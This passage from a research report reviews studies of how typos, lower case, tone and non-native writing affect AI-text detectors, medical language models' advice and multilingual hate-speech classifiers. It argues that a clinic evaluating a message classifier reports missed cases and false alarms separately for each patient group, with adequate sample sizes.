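The same edits made MAGE rate text as less likely to be AI-written and LastDE+ rate it as more likely. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions. Ratings generally changed more for more heavily edited documents, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4 percent of the variation. The claim that "AI detectors are biased against non-native writers" is therefore true of only some detectors.

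The absolute rates may be misleading because Park, Jeong and Kim converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a fixed threshold. Log-rank's 100 percent, for example, may reflect a badly placed threshold. The editors also improved style and word choice, so comparing the pairs doesn't isolate the effect of correcting errors. One of the researchers works for the editing company. The study includes no AI-generated texts, so Binoculars' near-perfect result doesn't show that it can detect them.

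### Typos and informal style in messages to medical models

The study by Gourabathina and colleagues, whose typo results appear at the start of this report, is the closest to the clinic's problem. They took 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a medical summary written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit, and made nine altered versions of each. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to change all letters to lower or upper case. They used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to change or remove the patient's gender, or to rewrite messages in an uncertain or a "colorful" (dramatic) tone.

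Each of the four models answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B then read the answers and recorded whether they told the patient to manage the problem at home, to visit a clinician, or to get a further resource such as a test. Because models sometimes change their advice when they see the same message twice, the team subtracted the rate at which this happened. These are the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

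| Alteration | Any change in advice | Change towards managing at home | Wrong change towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only cases for which the team had a clinician's answer, which is how it can exceed the one before it.

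Typos alone made the advice unstable but did not clearly shift it towards less care. Putting the messages in lower case shifted it by about 5 points, even though lower case leaves every word intact and is common in messages typed on phones. The dramatic tone did the most harm, but it is also the alteration most likely to change what a message means. A reader could reasonably judge a patient's symptoms differently after a model has exaggerated them, and clinicians did not label the altered messages.

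Overall accuracy stayed about the same after the alterations, so it did not reveal that the models more often gave wrong advice towards less care. When messages contained extra spaces, the models also made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men.

In a second experiment, the model diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 7.5 points with typos, depending on whether the model read a summary or held a conversation. But it fell by a similar amount with every other alteration, including changing the patient's gender where gender was irrelevant. Such different changes are unlikely to have such similar effects by chance, so something that all the altered cases shared may have contributed, which makes the figure poor evidence about typos in particular.

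Later studies support the broader finding that style affects medical models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) asked clinicians the same three questions and found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when only gender or style differed. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models lose accuracy when cases are retold in patients' voices. A language model wrote those retellings, so they have the same limits as other imitations.

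### Why missed cases and false alarms both need reporting by group

None of these tests fully shows whom the errors affect. NoisyHate contains no harmless comments, the detector studies by Liang and colleagues and by Park, Jeong and Kim report little or nothing about how missed AI text varies by group, and the LionGuard figures combine both kinds of error into one score. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) show how misleading such omissions can be. They tested five moderation systems in eleven languages on harmless text that looked hateful, such as a message quoting an insult to condemn it, and on hateful text that contained no slurs or swear words.

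The Hindi cases use Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do online. These are the results for three of the systems, as percentages of harmless cases flagged and hateful cases missed:

| Language | Keyword list: flagged | Keyword list: missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: missed | PolyGuard: flagged | PolyGuard: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
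| Arabic | 4.3 | 100.0 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

All three systems miss far more of the hateful cases in Hindi than in English. If Sabadin and colleagues had reported only false alarms, the systems would appear to treat Hindi speakers most fairly. The keyword list matches nothing in the Hindi cases because its Hindi words are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. A Hindi test set in Devanagari could have missed this failure.

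Reporting only missed cases can mislead in the opposite way. A fourth system, a toxicity classifier, missed just 18.6 percent of the hateful Hindi cases but flagged 57.7 percent of the harmless ones. The two errors can also rise together. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases than in any other language and missed more hateful ones than in any language except Hindi.

A different threshold would not fix this. Sabadin and colleagues calculated the AUC, the probability that a system gives a random hateful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3Guard 8B reached 0.84 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. With an AUC near 0.5, moving the threshold to catch more hateful cases also flags more harmless ones, and vice versa. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the cases were readable.

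A larger model didn't help these two groups much either. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but AUC rose by only 0.04 in Arabic and didn't change in Hindi. The gap therefore widened, which a buyer who saw only the improved average would miss.

The study has weaknesses. Its cases come from templates rather than real messages, and experts wrote them separately for each language, so some languages may have harder cases. The Qwen3Guard models and PolyGuard are designed to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate comments. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops competing technology. These weaknesses don't affect the keyword list's result in Hindi, where it flagged nothing and so raised no false alarms but missed every hateful case.

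Gaps between the best and worst of many groups can also arise by chance. In a simulation by Sabadin and colleagues, ten groups all had a true error rate of 10 percent, yet the best and worst differed by an average of 9.2 points with 100 cases per group and 4.6 points with 400. A tester can estimate the gap to expect by chance by shuffling the results among the groups many times, keeping each group's size the same, and recalculating the gap each time. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap between languages in missed cases was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance. The gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, against 11.6 expected, so ranking the languages by false alarms would have been meaningless.

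The clinic would therefore need to report missed and false alarms separately for each group of patients, with the number of messages used to calculate each rate. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 cases per group to detect an error rate of 20 percent in one group when the rate in the others is 10 percent, and about 800 to detect a rate of 15 percent. The clinic would need that many urgent messages and that many non-urgent ones from each group. If it has only 20 urgent messages from Spanish speakers and the classifier misses two, the measured rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could be between about 3 and 30 percent.
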